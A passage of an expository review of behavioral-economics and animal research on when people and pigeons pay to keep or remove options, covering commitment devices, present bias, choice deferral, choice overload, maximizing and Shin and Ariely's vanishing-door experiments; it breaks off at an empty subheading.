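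A second treatment gives better evidence that people paid for flexibility partly because of uncertainty. The high target was now 30 sums, 70 sums or a coin toss between the two, and workers would learn the result of the toss after choosing a contract but before starting work. Of the 61 people who passed the attention checks, 41% paid for flexibility when the target was random, compared with 23% when they knew it would be 30 and 16% when they knew it would be 70. Someone who thinks $0.40 is enough for 30 sums but not for 70 has a good reason to keep the low target available only if they don't yet know the result of the toss. Some people still paid for flexibility when they knew the target, which could be because they were unsure how tired or bored they would get, or because they liked having options.

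Toussaert used curiosity to test whether people want fewer options. Participants did a tedious attention task for pay and could give up some of their earnings to read a strange personal story written by someone else in the room. They ranked having no access to the story, being able to choose whether to read it, and having to read it. Toussaert classified between 23% and 36% of them as self-control types, who ranked no access first, the choice second and having to read it last. Only 2.5% fitted the standard models in which people remove a temptation because they expect to give in.

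A random draw gave some of the self-control types the choice they had wanted to avoid. Virtually all of them had predicted that they would resist, so it is unlikely that they wanted to avoid the choice simply because they expected to give in some of the time. Only one read the story, while more than 20% of the other participants did. Participants who had access to the story performed worse on the task, which suggests that resisting took some effort, though just knowing the story was there may have distracted them.

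People may dislike extra options even without an obvious temptation. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) asked subjects to value different menus. Subjects valued a menu at significantly less than its best item, and adding a worse item lowered its value. However, they valued the menu more when the worse items were better. Temptation does not easily account for this. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people may be afraid of choosing badly, or may judge a menu by a general impression of everything on it. If the reason is fear of choosing badly, a person with a 10% chance of mistakenly taking an item worth 4 instead of one worth 10 would value the pair at 9.4, or at 9.8 if the worse item were worth 8.

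Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that the same person's attitude toward having options changed from one menu to another, depending on her preferences over the items, so it would be a mistake to sort people into those who like options and those who don't. They had expected it to matter whether she could compare the items, and when she became able to. This variation may help explain why Dean and McNeill found so little demand for smaller menus and Le Lec and Tarroux found a general aversion to choice.

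*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) tested whether people would pay for flexibility or commitment. Participants could choose immediately between a voucher that protected their privacy and a more valuable one that did not, or they could decide later. Waiting was costly in one treatment, and committing to privacy in advance was costly in another. Only 14.4% paid for flexibility and 10% for commitment. When deciding immediately was the disadvantaged option, 60.8% chose to wait, but many of them may only have been avoiding the cost, so the two smaller figures are better evidence of what people would give up.

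## Paying to remove one's own future options, from pigeons in 1972 to field trials today

It can be worth paying to remove an option that one expects to take and later regret. The economist Robert Strotz analyzed this problem in the mid-1950s. A person may prefer the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one once she can have it immediately. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) recounts one of Strotz's examples, the Christmas Club, a savings scheme that became popular during the Great Depression and made its members save all year for their Christmas shopping.

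Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement by which people restrict or penalize their own future choices. Unlike Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, the person in Strotz's account wants the temptation gone only because she expects to give in.

### How a preference reverses

Present bias is a simple way to model the reversal. A person with present bias values an immediate reward in full and any later reward at a fraction β (beta) of its worth. Suppose β is 0.5, and she can have a reward of 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 11.

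| | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to her on day 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Worth to her on day 10 | 60 | 50 |

On day 0 she prefers the 100, but if she can still choose on day 10, she will take the 60. Keeping both options is therefore worth 30 to her on day 0, while having only the 100 is worth 50, so she would pay up to 20 that day to have the 60 removed.

She will pay only if she expects the reversal. If she wrongly believes she will hold out for the 100, removing the 60 seems pointless. Economists call people "sophisticated" if they predict their own present bias and "naive" if they don't.

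Impatience alone does not produce a reversal. Suppose a reward loses half its worth with every day of delay. On day 10 she again prefers the 60, because the 100 is still a day away and worth only 50 to her. But she also preferred the 60 on day 0, when ten more days of delay shrank both rewards by the same proportion, so she never wants to remove the option of taking it. In this pattern, called exponential discounting, each unit of delay takes off the same percentage. Kurth-Nelson and Redish explain that measurements in people and animals show a different pattern, with value falling steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

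### Pigeons that give up a key

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, first offered pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second delay. The birds invariably took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier decision between two paths with equal waits. One led to the same choice between the two rewards, and the other led only to the larger reward. When the wait was short, the pigeons took the path that kept both options open and then chose the smaller reward, but when it was long, they took the path that led only to the larger one.

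A formula that researchers often fit to such data gives the value of a reward of size A after a delay D as

value = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. With delays in seconds and k set at 1 for illustration, the small reward is worth 2 when it is immediate, and the large one is worth 4/5, or 0.8. If the bird decides 10 seconds earlier, the small reward is worth 2/11, or 0.18, and the large one 4/15, or 0.27. The preference switches when T is 3 seconds. A more patient bird would switch sooner.

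The reversal also occurs when both rewards remain available. Mazur's textbook chapter *Choice* describes a 1981 experiment in which Green and three colleagues let pigeons choose between 2 seconds of grain after a 2-second delay and 6 seconds of grain after a 6-second delay. The birds took the smaller reward on nearly every trial. Trials started every 40 seconds whatever the bird chose, so taking the smaller reward saved no time and gave the bird only a third as much grain. When the experimenters added 18 seconds to both delays, the birds chose the larger reward more than 80% of the time.

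Rachlin and Green's pigeons may therefore have been comparing a small meal after T seconds with a large one after T + 4, regardless of how many keys would light up in between. George Ainslie's 1974 experiment came closer to testing whether a pigeon would act specifically to remove an option. Pecking a key brought a small amount of food immediately, while leaving it alone brought a larger amount later. Most of the ten birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added an earlier key, of a different color, that prevented the immediate reward from being offered. Only three of the ten birds learned to peck it consistently, but they did not peck it when it had no such effect, which rules out a simple liking for the early key.

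Pigeons will also choose to face a penalty for taking a smaller, sooner reward. In *Commitment using punishment*, they chose between two paths that both led to a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. On one path, a period of darkness followed the smaller reward. The longer the wait before the final choice, the more the pigeons preferred the path with the penalty. They could still take the smaller reward on that path, and occasionally they did.

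The pattern reverses with punishments, as expected if delay weakens the influence of bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mazur describes rats that tended to choose a large, delayed shock over a smaller, sooner one. When they could commit a few seconds before the trial began, they often committed to the smaller, sooner shock.

An animal need not foresee its own weakness to behave this way. A pigeon that has often taken the two-key path has learned that it ends in a small meal, and can avoid it for that reason. Kurth-Nelson and Redish examined four computer models that learn from reward and discount delays non-exponentially. Three of them did so only in special cases and could not learn to commit themselves. The fourth consisted of many simple learners running in parallel, each with its own estimates and its own exponential discount rate. Their average discounting came close to the curve found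 in animals. This model learned to take the path with no choice, although no part of it represented a future lapse. Kurth-Nelson and Redish say it is unknown whether people need insight into their impulses before they will commit themselves.

The model also predicts that the most impulsive agents will most strongly prefer commitment, provided they can commit far enough in advance. *Restricting Temptations* provides some support for this in people, from two laboratory studies of 58 and 20 participants that compared several tasks with equal rewards and delays. Participants chose the larger, later reward more often when they could rule out the smaller one beforehand than when they had to resist it throughout the delay. The participants who were worst at resisting benefited most from being able to commit.

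### Trials outside the laboratory

In 2002, Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. These deadlines improved performance, but not always as much as deadlines set by someone else. A person with no self-control problem would have no reason to set herself such a deadline, because she could finish early without risking the penalty.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered a locked savings account to customers of a small rural bank in the Philippines. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary one, so clients received nothing extra for giving up access. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women were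 more likely to open one if their answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than about the future. Men showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos more among clients assigned to the offer, including those who turned the account down, than among clients the bank had not contacted. The difference equaled 81% of what clients had saved before the trial, but it was only about $8. The lock may not explain all of it, because marketers visited clients to stress the importance of saving, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that giving an account a specific purpose may itself encourage people to save.

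In another Philippine trial, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account into which they deposited their own money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, roughly a quarter of them (3 divided by 11) quit because of it.

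Most of the rest lost by making the commitment. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research center that specializes in trials on poverty, reports that 66% of those who signed up failed. It also cautions that some participants' frequent contact with deposit collectors may explain part of the success. The same trial offered other smokers free cards to help them manage their cravings. More than 99% accepted, but a year later fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they were.

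*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) followed data-entry workers in India for a year. The workers could choose a contract that paid them less if their output was low and no more than usual if it was high. A worker who cared only about pay had no reason to take it, since she could work just as hard without the risk. Yet workers chose it 36% of the time, and using it increased output by as much as an 18% rise in the rate per item would have. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, however, workers assigned to a target did not earn more, because they missed it so often.

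Workers who seemed to need the contracts most chose them more often. Workers tended to work harder as payday approached, some much more than others. IDP's *What is the importance of self control at work*, a Brazilian university's summary of the trial, reports that after two months of experience, workers whose effort rose sharply near payday were 20 percentage points, or 73%, more likely to choose the penalty contract. Those figures imply a rate of about 47% for these workers and 27% for the others. The association grew with experience, as one would expect if people were learning about their own habits rather than choosing at random.

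### Free commitment and paid commitment

A person who accepts a free restriction may want it very little. Ashraf's savers gave up access to their money but no interest. The smokers and data-entry workers paid only if they failed, so anyone confident of succeeding could regard the contract as free. Only an amount that people give up whether or not they succeed shows directly what they would pay to lose an option.

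There is little evidence that people pay much to restrict their own choices. Of the 202 Philippine savers, 167 also paid a small fee for a locked box to which only the bank had the key. They may have been paying partly for convenience, because the box let them save small amounts between trips to the bank and was easy to break open. In the 2026 privacy experiment, few people paid to commit themselves.

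Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, notes that usually only a minority of subjects accept commitments, and that they rarely pay much for them. In an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, commitment was popular only when it was free. Very few commitment products of this kind have reached the market without help from behavioral economists. Even stickK, a website where people stake money on their own goals, was co-founded by the economists Ian Ayres and Dean Karlan. Karlan also worked on the savings and smoking trials, and Giné and colleagues disclosed the connection in their paper.

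Laibson names one exception, Frank Schilbach's experiment on alcohol and self-control among cycle-rickshaw drivers in India, published in 2019. Schilbach offered drivers a choice between a guaranteed sum of money and the same sum on condition that they stayed sober. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) report in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that between 31% and 55% chose the conditional payment, and that demand held up when commitment cost money, whereas it had collapsed in Augenblick's study. These drivers were therefore giving up money for an incentive to stay sober, which is the strongest evidence of willingness to pay in any of these trials.

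### Why demand is usually low

Laibson's explanation is that commitment destroys option value. In his model, a person has a one-hour chore to do and loses $5 for each day she delays. The effort costs her the equivalent of $20 on average, but the cost varies with how busy she is, and she learns each day's cost only when that day comes. Her β is 0.7.

If the cost were $20 every day, she would be tempted to wait, because doing the chore tomorrow would seem to cost 0.7 × ($20 + $5), or $17.50. She would feel the same way the next day, so a deadline would help her. But if the cost each day is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $40, the model implies that she will do the chore on the first day it costs less than about $14.70. Her expected total cost, including the delays, is about $16. If she instead commits to doing it on day one, her expected cost is $20. She is better off keeping her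 freedom, even though she knows she will procrastinate.

Someone without present bias would do the chore whenever it cost less than $20, and her expected total cost would be $15. Procrastination therefore costs the biased person only about $1. That is the most she could gain from any commitment device, so a small fee can eliminate demand. Laibson finds that a price of $5, including the trouble of setting up the contract, does so in most of the cases he considers.

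Naivety reduces demand further. If the person in the model believes her β is 0.85 when it is really 0.7, she underestimates how long she will delay, so a deadline seems less useful. A fee of $3.53 is then enough to deter her even when the cost of the chore hardly varies. A completely naive person would see no use for a deadline.

Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people who would never restrict themselves may still end up with fewer options, because they join organizations whose members have done well in the past without understanding why those members did well. If the organization's restrictions were part of the reason, a newcomer accepts them without having wanted to be restricted, much as a pigeon takes the no-choice path because it has led to better meals.

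### Commitments in opposite directions

Laibson's argument makes the high take-up in some trials harder to explain. Carrera and colleagues tested whether people who accept commitments really want them. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. When the minimum was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. Such figures would normally count as evidence that many people know they lack self-control.

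But the experimenters also offered contracts that paid $80 only if participants went to the gym less, for example no more than 11 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these offers. Of those who accepted a contract to go more, nearly half also accepted one to go less at the same threshold. Someone who wants to commit to at least 12 visits cannot also want to commit to 11 or fewer. People who accepted one kind of contract were also more likely than others to accept the other kind.

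Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what a contract is worth, and that others like to say yes or feel some pressure to. When few people want a contract, random mistakes raise the number who accept it, because more people can accept by mistake than refuse by mistake. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, 14% will accept it, and about two-thirds of them won't want it.

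Carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. Only 3.5% of participants failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who showed signs of inattention or confusion reduced demand for the "fewer visits" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Participants also weren't simply mistaking one kind of contract for the other, since those who expected to make frequent visits correctly thought they were more likely to succeed under a "more visits" contract and less likely under a "fewer visits" contract.

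The gym members did have a self-control problem, and they partly knew it. Without any incentive, they predicted an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. When Carrera and colleagues asked what they would pay for a reward of a few dollars per visit, they offered more than they expected to earn from it. From how these offers rose with the reward, the researchers estimated that members valued each additional future visit at between $1.78 and $3.00. Members who offered a larger premium over their expected earnings were barely more likely to accept a commitment contract. When the experimenters showed members their past attendance and told them that members tended to be overoptimistic, the premium rose, but acceptance of the "more visits" contracts fell by 8 percentage points.

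Laibson's account can explain that drop. A person who learns that she is more likely to skip the gym than she thought also learns that she is more likely to lose the $80. She may want to exercise more and still be right to refuse the contract. Some of those who accepted should perhaps have refused. The 12-visit contract increased attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who wanted it, but 35% of those who accepted it missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who accepted it were $18.69 worse off on average, even counting the health benefits of the extra exercise.

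John (2019), in *When Commitment Fails*, found a similar problem with savings. Low-income clients chose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for missing it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to change their behavior. A client who fully understood her self-control problem would have picked a large enough penalty or refused the account, but one who only partly understood it could pay for a commitment she did not keep.

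The share of people who accept a free commitment is a poor estimate of how many want fewer options, and most of the trials did not offer the opposite contract as a check. But the gym results do not discredit every earlier trial. Just over half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more refused the opposite one, and some of them may have understood what they were choosing. Random error also cannot easily explain the choices of the Indian data-entry workers, since those with the largest payday effects became more likely to choose penalties as they gained experience.

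Living things do not always prefer more options, even on a cautious reading of the human trials. Rachlin and Green's pigeons stopped preferring the two-key path when the wait was long enough, Ainslie's three birds pecked a key whose only effect was to remove another, and Hayes's pigeons came to prefer the forced-choice side. The low demand for commitment among people is weak evidence that they like options as such, because a person in Laibson's model keeps her freedom only to save an expected $4. The pigeons' choices don't show a dislike of options as such either, because the key they gave up would have left them with less food.

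## Putting off choices, searching for the best and keeping decisions reversible, 1992 onward

People can keep their options open without paying anyone by postponing a decision or declining to choose now, which is called choice deferral. They can still lose a lot by waiting. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) mentions employees who put off joining any of the pension plans open to them, and patients who delayed treatment, often harming their health, because they were torn between two therapies. Some doctors who were willing to prescribe a drug when it was the only one available prescribed nothing when there were two.

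### Conflict between good options

The psychologists Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, proposed that people put off a decision when they can't find a convincing reason to prefer one option. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the experiments. In one, people looked through a list of 12 gambles and then saw two of them. They could pick one, or pay $1 to add a third drawn at random from the list. Some had a hard choice between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35. For others, the second gamble was a 65% chance of $14, plainly worse than the first. A parallel version used student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus, and people who kept searching risked losing the apartments they had already found. On average, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the two conflicted and 40% of the time when one was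 clearly better.

The extra gamble should have been worth less to the people with the dilemma. Both pairs included the 65% chance of $15, so their best option was at least as good as the other group's, and a random addition was no more likely to beat it. Uncertainty about one's own tastes does not explain the result either, because in Kreps's model a new item adds less to a more varied menu. Some who paid may have hoped for a gamble that would make the decision easier.

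In another experiment, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. Separate groups saw different offers.

| Offer | Would wait |
|---|---|
| Popular Sony on sale at $99 | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa on sale at $169 | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105 | 24% |

Adding a good competitor made waiting more popular, and adding a poor one made it less popular.

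### When an extra option makes "none" more popular

If each buyer ranks the Sony, the better Aiwa and waiting, and takes her favorite, then adding the Aiwa cannot raise the share of people who wait. Anyone who waits when both players are on sale must rank waiting above each of them, so she would also wait if only the Sony were on sale. The students' answers violated this rule, which economists call regularity.

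However, the rule assumes that waiting is worth the same whatever is on the menu. That is reasonable for "none" but not for "not yet", because a person who waits may learn more about the items she has seen. Suppose a CD player is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 more than its price to a buyer, and she can find out which by waiting. If there is only one player, finding out doesn't help, because she would buy it either way. If there are two such players, independent of each other, she can expect to gain 60 by buying now and 70 by finding out first, since there is a three in four chance that at least one is worth 80 more than its price. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 to wait. The students who wanted to learn more about the two models before choosing may have reasoned in roughly this way. Shafir and colleagues consider a related objection, that a second bargain may suggest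 there are more to be found.

Tversky and Shafir ran another experiment that avoids both problems. They offered 80 students $1.50 to fill out a questionnaire, then let them exchange the money for a prize. When the prize was a metal pen, 75% took it. When students could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, only 47% took either prize, so the share who kept the money rose from 25% to 53%. The students could see the pens and had no opportunity to decide later. The result clearly violates regularity, although each group had only about 40 students.

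Gerasimou's model allows for such violations by letting the appeal of opting out depend on the menu. In the version that is simplest to interpret, the probability of choosing item a from menu A is

P(a) = [u(a) / sum of u(b) over all b in A]²

where u measures how attractive each item is. It is as if the person compared the items twice, imperfectly, and chose only if both comparisons picked the same one. She always accepts a single item. With two equally attractive items, she defers half of the time. If a third item is eight times as attractive as either, deferral falls to 34%, because there is now a clear winner. A fourth item that matches the third raises it to 60%. Gerasimou calls this a "roller-coaster" effect, and it would make a simple count of options a poor guide to whether people will put off choosing.

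The basic model gets part of the CD player result wrong. It predicts that nobody defers when there is only one item, so adding an inferior item can only increase deferral. In the experiment, 34% of students would wait when only the Sony was on sale, and adding the inferior Aiwa reduced that percentage.

### Close options, and trouble with replication

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested why people put off hard choices. In the first study, 190 students imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They could buy, collect more information or look for other brands. When they saw one attractive model, an average of 41% put off buying across the four products. Adding a second, about equally attractive model raised this to about 52%, while adding an inferior one lowered it to about 28%.

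Deferral was about as common when the two attractive models differed in two features as when they differed in four. If people were deferring to avoid trade-offs, more trade-offs should have led to more deferral. Dhar concluded that deferral depended on how close the models were in overall appeal. In a second study, 300 students first saw the same five models, so that they could not infer anything about what else was on sale from the smaller menu they saw next. On average, 36% deferred when offered one model, 47% when offered a second, equally attractive model as well, and 18% when the second model was inferior.

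Thirty students then made similar choices while thinking aloud. Those who put off choosing between two attractive models had voiced an average of 2.6 thoughts in favor of one and 2.4 in favor of the other. Those who chose had voiced an average of 2.6 in favor of the model they took and 1.4 in favor of the one they left. In a fourth study, having to rate every feature of two models before deciding made students 17 percentage points more likely to put off the choice, apparently because the rating made the models seem more equally appealing.

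A buyer can have good reason to wait when two models look about equally good. If she is unsure how good they are, a little more information could easily reverse her ranking, which is unlikely when one model is far ahead. But the models may also look close because they are about equally good. If their worth to her can never differ by more than $2, learning which is better can gain her at most $2. She may not be able to tell which situation she is in. Neither situation explains why adding an inferior model made people more likely to buy, since it did not improve the better one.

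Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) cast doubt on the whole pattern in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*. Simonson had helped write *Reason-based choice* thirty years earlier. The three researchers reanalyzed published data and reported 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total, some repeating the original experiments and others testing the same idea in new ways. The replications compared choices that required a trade-off with choices that offered a single option or a pair in which one was clearly better. They also compared hard trade-offs with easy ones. The results led the researchers to doubt that the earlier findings can be replicated, and they called for more research to find a robust link between conflict and deferral.

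The new data should count for much more than the original experiments because they come from so many participants, while the originals typically had a few hundred students or fewer. People may still put off hard decisions in everyday life, but the percentages from the 1990s are not good estimates of how often this happens. It is also no longer safe to assume that adding a second good option will make people wait.

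### Waiting for news that may not matter

Shafir and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could pay to postpone a decision. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap vacation in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but they could keep it open for one more day by paying a nonrefundable $5 fee. Some students didn't yet know their exam result but would learn it during the extra day. Others already knew that they had passed, or that they had failed.

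| | Buy now | Don't buy | Pay $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

A student who would go to Hawaii whether she passed or failed her exam gains nothing by waiting for the result. Shafir and colleagues infer that many students were willing to pay for information that would not change their decision. They suggest that students who know they passed see the trip as a reward and those who know they failed see it as a consolation, but those who don't know yet have no definite reason to go.

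The table does not establish that the fee was wasteful, because each student saw only one version. Some might have wanted the trip only to celebrate and others only to console themselves, and both would have had good reason to wait. The $5 fee was also small enough to be worth paying for a one-in-twenty chance that the result would save a student from a trip worth $100 less to her than its price. It is harder to explain why some students paid when they already knew their result. Perhaps they wanted more time to think, but the scenario gave them no reason to expect news. This experiment has replicated better than the ones on conflict. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 study by Ziano and colleagues that found a somewhat larger effect of the unknown result than the original had. The same study did not reproduce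 a companion finding about gambles.

*Weighing waiting* discusses a similar case, in which students put off signing up for a course until they know which of two instructors will teach it. The paper notes that when students knew from the start that the less desirable instructor would teach, and could not defer, they overwhelmingly signed up. So for most of them, learning who would teach could not have changed the decision. Waiting to find out would be sound only if the delay had no drawbacks or if the students valued knowing for some other reason, such as peace of mind.

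People may also defer a decision just because it seems important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) reports seven experiments in which people tended to put off important decisions, even when doing so cost money and brought no material benefit. Important decisions usually deserve more thought, so people may have learned to treat importance as a sign that waiting is worthwhile. Those who follow this cue will often be right, but they will also delay at a loss when there is nothing to learn by waiting.

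### Too many jams

The best-known evidence that extra options can stop people from choosing is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. On two Saturdays, they set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams, and gave everyone who approached it a $1 discount coupon. Collins reports in *Not the jam study again* that 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with almost 30% at the small one.

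Out of every 100 shoppers who passed each display, about 12 bought jam after stopping at the small one and only about 2 after stopping at the large one. The large display may have attracted more idle browsers, which would lower the percentage of stoppers who bought. But that can't fully explain the result, because extra browsers would not reduce the number of buyers per 100 passers-by.

Later experiments did not consistently find the same effect. In the meta-analysis *Can there ever be too many options?*, Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder (2010) pooled results from 63 conditions in 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero, but the results varied a good deal, so extra options may have helped in some experiments and done harm in others. The researchers identified several conditions that might be necessary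 for choice overload, but none that was enough to produce it reliably.

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found more support for choice overload. Overload was more likely when the decision was difficult, the options were complex, people were unsure what they wanted, or people were trying to choose with little effort. Once the researchers accounted for such conditions, the overall effect of a larger assortment was significant. They also found that deferral, regret, dissatisfaction and switching options were equally good measures of overload.

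The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. The average effect across all experiments depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran, and it can be zero even if overload occurs under some conditions. But anyone who sorts existing experiments by their conditions has some freedom in how to do it, so predicting where overload will appear and then finding it there would be more convincing. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also starting to accumulate. UCLA Anderson Review describes a large field experiment on the shopping site Alibaba that examined at what point extra options put customers off. The jam study is therefore a poor basis for a general claim that people with more options are less likely to choose one.

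The gain from adding options shrinks quickly as a menu grows, which may partly explain overload when it occurs. By the same calculation as for the pigeons' keys, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 6 jams is worth 0.86 on average and the best of 24 is worth 0.96. A shopper who insists on trying all 24 tastes 18 more jams for an extra 0.10. She could instead taste six and buy the best of those, so the large display is a burden mainly if she feels she has to find the best jam on the table.

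### Looking for the best

Psychologists distinguish maximizers, who try to find the best option, from satisficers, who stop at the first one that is good enough. According to Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice*, the strongest maximizers compare more products than satisficers do, both before and after buying, and take longer to decide. They also keep thinking about the alternatives they had no time to investigate.

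In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) developed a questionnaire to measure maximizing, the tendency to search for the best option. In seven samples, people who scored higher reported less happiness, optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and more depression, perfectionism and regret.

Some of this may be due to the questionnaire. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* examines how researchers measure maximizing and quotes one of the 13 items, which says that the respondent treats relationships like clothes and expects to try on many before finding a perfect fit. Someone might agree because she has high standards or because her relationships have gone badly. If enough items measure disappointment as well as high standards, scores will correlate with unhappiness even if looking for the best doesn't make anyone unhappy.

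Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, measured maximizing in students in the fall of their final year, then followed them as they looked for jobs. High scorers found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than those of low scorers. Yet they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse throughout the search. A statistical analysis linked these differences to two habits of maximizers, who relied more on outside sources of information and dwelt more on the options they had and the ones they had missed.

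The students filled in the questionnaire before they had finished looking for jobs, so the salaries they eventually got cannot have shaped their scores. But Iyengar and colleagues did not assign anyone to be a maximizer, so something else could explain both the higher pay and the dissatisfaction. Ambitious students, for example, might aim for better-paid professions and also be harder to please. The study therefore doesn't show that a student who stopped insisting on the best job would be happier, or that she would earn less. Nothing in the salaries suggests that the maximizers' longer search was wasted, but comparing salaries would not capture any dissatisfaction the search itself caused.

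### Decisions that one can take back

A reversible decision lets people choose now and keep the alternatives, so under the option value formula it is never worse than a final one unless it costs more. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people are happier with reversible decisions. Photography students chose which of their prints to keep, and only some could change their minds later. The students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked them less. In a further study, most participants wanted the opportunity to change their minds.

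Gilbert and Ebert explain that people normally come to like what they have chosen, and that the chance of exchanging it interferes with this. The option value formula leaves out this effect because it gives a print the same value whether or not its owner can return it. Suppose a student has a one-in-five chance of exchanging her print for one she likes better by 10 points, so that the right to exchange is worth 2 points to her on average. If having that right makes her like whatever she keeps 3 points less, she would be better off without it. Bernheim and colleagues' objection to inferring welfare from choices applies here, because the students' wish to keep the option doesn't show how they would feel while they had it.

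There seems to be no published direct replication of the photography experiment, and after what happened to the research on conflict and deferral, a single result from 2002 deserves some caution. The students did not expect that being able to change their choice would make them like their prints less, so they cannot have weighed that loss against the protection from a bad choice. Someone who did weigh it might still reasonably prefer a reversible choice. If the effect is real, experience may not correct the students' mistaken expectation, because someone who always keeps her decisions reversible never finds out how much she would have liked a final one.

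## The 2004 door experiments on paying to stop options from disappearing

Gilbert and Ebert's photography students did not have to do anything to keep the right to exchange a print, but some options lapse unless people keep spending time or money on them. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) describe a student who cannot decide whether to become a computer programmer or a poet. He has to keep taking classes in both, and may end up competent in each but expert in neither. Shin and Ariely ran four experiments to test whether the threat of losing an option makes people spend more on it than it is worth.

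People might overspend to keep options because they enjoy having a choice, which is how Shin and Ariely interpreted Catania's work with pigeons. They might also overspend because they dislike losing things. Earlier experiments had found that people value an object more once they own it, and Shin and Ariely suspected that people become attached to options in a similar way. Aversion to option loss is the tendency to spend more on keeping an option than its option value justifies, because the option would otherwise disappear.

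### The game

The player sees a red, a blue and a green door on a computer screen. Clicking on a door takes her into a room, where each click pays a small random sum. Some rooms pay more evenly than others. She has a fixed number of clicks, and a counter shows how many remain. Switching rooms uses a click that pays nothing, so each switch costs her what she would have earned by clicking in a room. Researchers call this kind of game a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and must learn their payoffs by trying them.

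For some players, all three doors stay available throughout. For the others, each click shrinks the doors of the two rooms they are not in by a fifteenth of their original width. Clicking a shrinking door once restores it to full size, but a door that goes 15 clicks without a visit disappears for the rest of the game. A player can keep all three doors open by moving to the next room on every seventh click, which takes about 14 switches in 100 clicks.

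### More switching under threat

In Experiment 1, 157 people played with 100 clicks each. Every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, but the instructions omitted this. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms an average of 16.70 times, compared with 7.47 times for players whose doors were permanent.

The timing of the switches suggests that players were reacting to the shrinking doors. Players with permanent doors switched most during their first ten clicks, when they knew least about the rooms, while those with vanishing doors switched most during the next ten, when a neglected door was first about to disappear. Both groups switched less as the game went on, but the difference persisted. In the last ten clicks, when a new discovery could add little to their earnings, players with vanishing doors still switched 1.27 times on average, compared with 0.75 times for the others.

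Since all the rooms paid the same on average, the best strategy was to pick one and stay there, which would have earned just under $3. Players whose doors could vanish earned 14% less than that, and players with permanent doors earned 8% less, so the threat accounts for about 6 percentage points, or about 18 cents a person. The New York Times article *The Advantages of Closing a Few Doors* (2008) reported that the vanishing doors cut players' earnings by 15%. That is close to those players' whole shortfall in Experiment 1, but more than half of that shortfall also occurred when no door could vanish.

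Shin and Ariely acknowledge that these losses are not evidence of irrational behavior. A player could only find out that the rooms were equal by trying them, so while she was still learning, she had good reason to stop one from vanishing.

### Practice and a description of the payoffs

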